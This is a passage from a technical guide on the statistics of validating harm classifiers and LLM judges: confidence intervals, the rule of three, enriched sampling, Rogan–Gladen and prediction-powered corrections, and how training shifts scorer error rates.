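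| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | 250 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 2,500 | 50,000 |

A large total can therefore hide very weak evidence about recall, or very low recall. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports an example from BLiMP, a linguistics benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. Of the pairs tested, 5.5% were faulty. Language models that checked the pairs agreed with the majority of human judges about 94–95% of the time, but a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed 94.5% of the time. The models found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%.

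### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The intervals above are *exact binomial intervals*, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. They contain every true rate that doesn't make the observed count too surprising. If a scorer's recall were 55.5%, it would catch nine or more of 10 harmful outputs only 2.5% of the time, so 55.5% is the lower limit. If its recall were 99.7%, it would catch nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 99.7% is the upper limit. These intervals account only for chance variation in which outputs were sampled, assuming that the expert's labels are correct and the outputs are a random sample.

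For a scorer that caught nine of 10 harmful items, the formula in most textbooks, which relies on the normal distribution, gives an interval of 71% to 109%. If the scorer had caught all 10, the interval would have had zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. It favors the Wilson interval, which also has a simple formula, or a Bayesian interval over exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. For nine out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for a single rate, and advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, for fewer than 100 items. For recall, only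 the harmful items count toward these sample sizes.

Some of the results on Jev look less certain given the small samples. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of Jev's 10 confident misses, which is consistent with either judge catching as many as 45% of such misses.

When a scorer misses nothing at all, the calculation is simple. If its true miss rate is *m*, it catches all *n* harmful outputs with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

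*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier misses none of n harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% takes 59 harmful outputs with no misses, and showing that it is above 99% takes 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether a model produces harm. If a model produces no harm on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful output.

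A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A scorer with a true recall of 98% would catch all 59 harmful outputs only 30% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of outputs needed from 59 to 93. The developer has to choose the number of outputs beforehand, because labelling until the result looks good invalidates the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that stopping in response to the results requires a sequential method.

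### Whether *J* is positive

A small sample is often enough to show that a scorer would push training in the right direction, which depends on the sign of *J*. Suppose an expert labels 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, and the scorer has the error rates of the running example. The standard error of *J* is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 50) = 0.052

so the 95% interval is 0.85 ± 0.10. A much weaker scorer, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, would have an interval from about 0.11 to 0.49, which is still above zero.

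Both classes have to be large enough, though. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge's *J* of 0.36 against Expert A is based on only nine harmless dialogues, and its interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.65. Against Expert B, with 23 harmless dialogues, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.54. The judge was almost certainly better than chance on these dialogues, but we can't tell from the data whether it was poor or fairly decent.

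### Which of two scorers is better

Choosing between two good scorers takes far more data. Suppose one has a recall of 0.90 and the other 0.95, and the developer tests them on separate samples. The developer needs about 435 harmful outputs per scorer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of outputs are harmful, that means labelling about 8,700 random outputs per scorer.

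Testing both scorers on the same outputs halves the labelling, since each label is used for both. It reduces the labelling further if the scorers tend to miss the same outputs. Only the outputs on which they disagree help show which scorer is better, and when they share misses, there are fewer chance disagreements to obscure the difference.

| How the misses overlap | Harmful outputs to label, in total |
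|---|---|
| Separate samples | 870 |
| Same sample, independent misses | 437 |
| Same sample, half of the better scorer's misses shared | 312 |
| Same sample, all of the better scorer's misses shared | 155 |

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) builds an exact confidence bound on these disagreements. If two scorers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements that all favour the same scorer are therefore not significant at the 5% level, but six are.

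Jev and Llama-Guard-3 were tested on the same 267 harmful responses. Jev confidently missed 15 of them, and Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 14 others. That difference is too small to rank them by, because the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. A developer with this test set would do better to choose between them on other grounds, such as their false alarms or the form of their scores.

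### Whether the scorer has a rare blind spot

A random sample of 100 harmful outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of harm:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

For a kind that makes up 0.1% of harm, the chance of getting at least one example is 10%. Even one example may not help, because a single miss looks like an ordinary error. Three or more would be enough to suggest a pattern, but the chance of getting that many examples of the 1% kind is only 8%.

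A training run produces far more outputs than the expert reviews. At a harm rate of 20%, a run as long as those on Jev's scores would include about 150 examples of a kind that makes up 1% of harmful outputs, and 15 of a kind that makes up 0.1%. So a harm that the classifier misses can come up in training even if a careful audit didn't include it.

A small sample is useful again if the developer can name the kind of harm the scorer may be missing, though it is difficult to know which kinds to try. Ten examples written or collected for the purpose are enough to expose a complete blind spot, because a scorer that misses all 10 almost certainly has a recall below 31% on that kind.

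Kaur's analysis suggests searching for failures instead of enlarging a random sample. In her illustration, a search succeeds 90% of the time if the problem exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. One failed search then reduces the odds that the problem exists by a factor of nine. By comparison, suppose a scorer is suspected of missing one kind of harm, which makes up 1% of harmful outputs, and misses nothing else. If it catches all 100 harmful outputs in a random sample, the odds that this blind spot exists fall by a factor of only 2.7.

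Kaur chose those success rates to illustrate the formula, and nobody knows the equivalent rates for a search against a harm scorer. The second rate matters as much as the first because someone who tries hard enough will find a few misses in almost any scorer, and a search that always succeeds does little to help the developer judge which scorer is safer to train on.

### Labelling some of the outputs that passed

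Reviewers tend to check only the outputs that a scorer has flagged. Their labels measure the scorer's precision but not its recall, since every miss is among the unchecked outputs. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. It arises in medicine because doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose screening test was positive.

In a set of 10,000 outputs with a harm rate of 1%, the scorer from the running example flags 585 outputs, of which 90 are harmful, and passes 9,415, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose the expert labels all the flagged outputs and a random 200 of those that passed, and finds one harmful output among the 200. Counting the labels gives a recall of 90 out of 91, or 99%. But each of the 200 stands for about 47 outputs that passed, so the one miss represents an estimated 47, and the weighted estimate of recall is 90 out of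 137, or 66%.

Most samples of 200 would contain no misses, so estimated recall would be 100%. By the rule of three, however, up to 1.5% of the passed outputs could still be harmful. At 1.5%, there would be 140 misses and recall would be 39%.

*Enriched sampling* makes better use of the labels by choosing suspicious outputs more often and weighting each label by 1 divided by the probability of choosing that output. The weighting removes the bias from this selection, provided every output had some chance of being chosen. Pinterest uses this method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using risk scores to choose items increased the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times in three policy areas, and that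 the number of violations found is the limiting factor when violations are rare.

The gain depends on how strongly the sampling favours high scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the risk score made the interval 46% narrower. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide again, because a few violations with low scores carried very large weights.

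Other tests found similar gains. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that its method was more than six times as efficient as random sampling with 500 labels and very rare errors. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, drawing 60 items from each of 10 groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

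But enrichment cannot find misses that the risk score also fails to flag. Suppose a second scorer marks 415 of the 9,415 passed outputs as suspicious, and these contain eight of the 10 misses. The expert labels all 415 and a random 300 of the other 9,000. The expert will probably find eight misses among the suspicious outputs and none among the 300, for an estimated recall of 92%, close to the true 90%. But 300 clean labels are also consistent with about 90 more misses among the 9,000, which would mean a recall of 48%. This possibility deserves attention because known scorers often miss the same outputs.

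Weighting results by each group's share of outputs can also change which errors matter most. The audit of policies trained on Jev found eight confident misses among 60 responses that Jev passed but Qwen3Guard did not, and only two among 98 that both passed. If responses that both passed made up 90% of all outputs and those that only Jev passed made up 3%, confident misses in the first group would be 1.8% of all outputs, compared with 0.4% for the second. But the 1.8% estimate would rest on only two misses, and the interval for the miss rate in that group runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

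Random and enriched labels can complement each other. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a check of a safety judge on 100 random outputs and recommends a further audit concentrated on the boundary that most affects its results. Such an audit is good for finding errors, but it can contribute to a recall estimate only if the auditors record the selection probabilities.

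### Ratings that come in clusters

The calculations so far count every label as a separate piece of evidence. Labels from the same conversation, or on several answers to the same prompt, often go wrong together. If each cluster contains *k* labels with correlation ρ, then

effective number of labels = actual number / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The VERA-MH study had five ratings for each of its 90 conversations, or 450 in all. If the errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3, those ratings would carry about as much information as 205 independent ones. Counting the three clinicians' ratings separately gives 1,350 comparisons, but they still come from the same 90 conversations.

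Sampling several outputs per prompt, as GRPO does, can provide less information than sampling the same number of independent outputs. With the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for mathematics checkers, 400 outputs to 50 prompts would provide about as much information as 85 independent ones. A developer who wants to measure recall should normally label one output from each of many prompts.

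The upper limit given by the rule of three also depends on the unit counted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections in 20 independent components of a system, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Dividing the same components more finely gives no false detections in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

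Standard corrections for clustering don't work well on small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered version of the textbook formula gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked reliably across sample sizes.

### Estimating harm with an imperfect scorer

A developer usually has far more classifier scores than expert labels and would like to use both to estimate how much harm the policy produces. The share of flagged outputs is a poor estimate. In the running example, the classifier flags 22% of outputs when 20% are harmful, but it still flags 5.9% when only 1% are harmful, and most of those flags are false alarms.

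The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from epidemiology, works backwards from the flag rate *q*:

estimated harm rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (*q* − *f*) / *J*

With a flag rate of 22%, this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 20%. The developer has to estimate *t* and *f* from labelled outputs, and dividing by *J* magnifies any error in those estimates. When harm is rare, error in the false-alarm rate *f* matters most. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless labels and a true harm rate of 5%, the corrected estimate is uncertain by about ±7 percentage points, even if the classifier scores an unlimited number of outputs. Increasing the harmless labels to 1,000 reduces this to ±1.6 points.

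Experts could reduce the uncertainty to about ±1.3 points by labelling 1,050 random outputs from the policy and ignoring the scorer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven language-model judges they tested there was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though a judge was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

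The correction can fail when harm is very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses Jev to find police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus, which make up about one report in a thousand. With so few true cases, a small error in the false-alarm rate would outweigh them. The study therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by a keyword filter. In its labelled sample, about 78% of the selected reports are true cases. The cases the filter misses need a separate estimate.

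*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labels differently. An expert labels a random sample of the outputs under study, and the developer uses the sample to measure the scorer's average error:

estimated harm rate = flag rate on all outputs + (harm rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the scorer flags 7.25% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 8% and the expert finds 5.5% harmful. The estimate is 7.25% + 5.5% − 8%, or 4.75%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the expert's figure and gives the scorer a weight λ that depends on how useful its verdicts are:

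estimated harm rate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 it ignores the scorer, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI.

A scorer reduces the number of expert labels needed by an amount that depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the expert's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives a formula for planning studies that combine the two. With a ρ² of 0.70 and 2,000 scored outputs, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 labels without a scorer. Scoring more outputs can't reduce the number of expert labels below 1 − ρ² times the number needed without a scorer, which is 60 in this example.

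In the running example, ρ² is 0.67 at a harm rate of 20% but only 0.13 at 1%. If training reduces the harm rate from 20% to 1%, the scorer could replace up to two thirds of the expert labels before training but only about an eighth afterwards, even if its error rates stayed the same. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that rule, a scorer with a *J* of 0.85 is too poor to use for estimating a 1% harm rate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only marginal gains from PPI++ when the judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

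These corrections are still needed when a judge agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale, significance tests run directly on a judge's scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect".

### When training changes the error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction seems well suited to monitoring a training run, because the developer measures the scorer's error rates once, before training, and then needs only the flag rate at each checkpoint. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the harm rate changes, as long as the error rates stay the same.

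Training can easily break that condition. Suppose it reduces harm from 20% to 5%, mostly by removing kinds that the scorer catches, so that average recall falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The scorer then flags 0.50 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 7.25% of outputs. With the old error rates, the corrected harm rate is

(0.0725 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2.6%

which is about half the true figure. A falling false-alarm rate, which training also tends to produce, causes the same problem. In every row of the table, the true harm rate is 5%.

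| Error rates after training | Flag rate | Estimate using the old error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.25% | 5.0% |
| Recall falls to 0.50 | 7.25% | 2.6% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.03 | 7.35% | 2.8% |
| Both fall | 5.35% | 0.4% |

More scored outputs would narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind on real data by reusing a judge's error rates across two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

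A policy before and after training is also a pair of models, so the result applies fairly directly. The warning signs may also be subtle. On mathematics questions, the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still gave a confident estimate of a 9-point difference when the true difference was 0.3 points. Fiedler shows that the effect of mismatched error rates is proportional to 1/*J*, so this risk is greatest with weak scorers.

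The studies make different assumptions about the labels and reach different conclusions about which method is more reliable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because PPI becomes biased if the labelled outputs have a different harm rate from the outputs under study. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study, and prove that PPI is then more precise in large samples. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 labels, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the possible range.

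Both the harm rate and the error rates may change during training, so old labels are unreliable with either method. PPI++ is the better choice when there is a fresh random sample from the current policy. For the trained policy above, the best weight (λ) for the scorer's verdicts is only about 0.3, and the sample of 200 then gives an estimate of 5.3%, uncertain by about ±3 points. Using the old error rates would have given an estimate of 2.6% that looked much more precise.

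The fresh sample must be random, or at least drawn with known selection probabilities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference also assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels. This assumption matters to a developer who decides after each checkpoint what to sample next. Newer versions of the method allow the plan to depend on earlier labels.

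Fresh samples can also show whether recall has fallen, and a fairly small sample is enough to detect a large drop. Detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.50 with 80% power takes about 20 harmful outputs at each checkpoint, while detecting a drop to 0.80 takes about 200. At a harm rate of 5%, finding 20 harmful outputs means labeling about 400 random outputs. If training reduces the harm rate to 1%, it means labeling about 2,000, unless enriched sampling can find the harmful outputs sooner.
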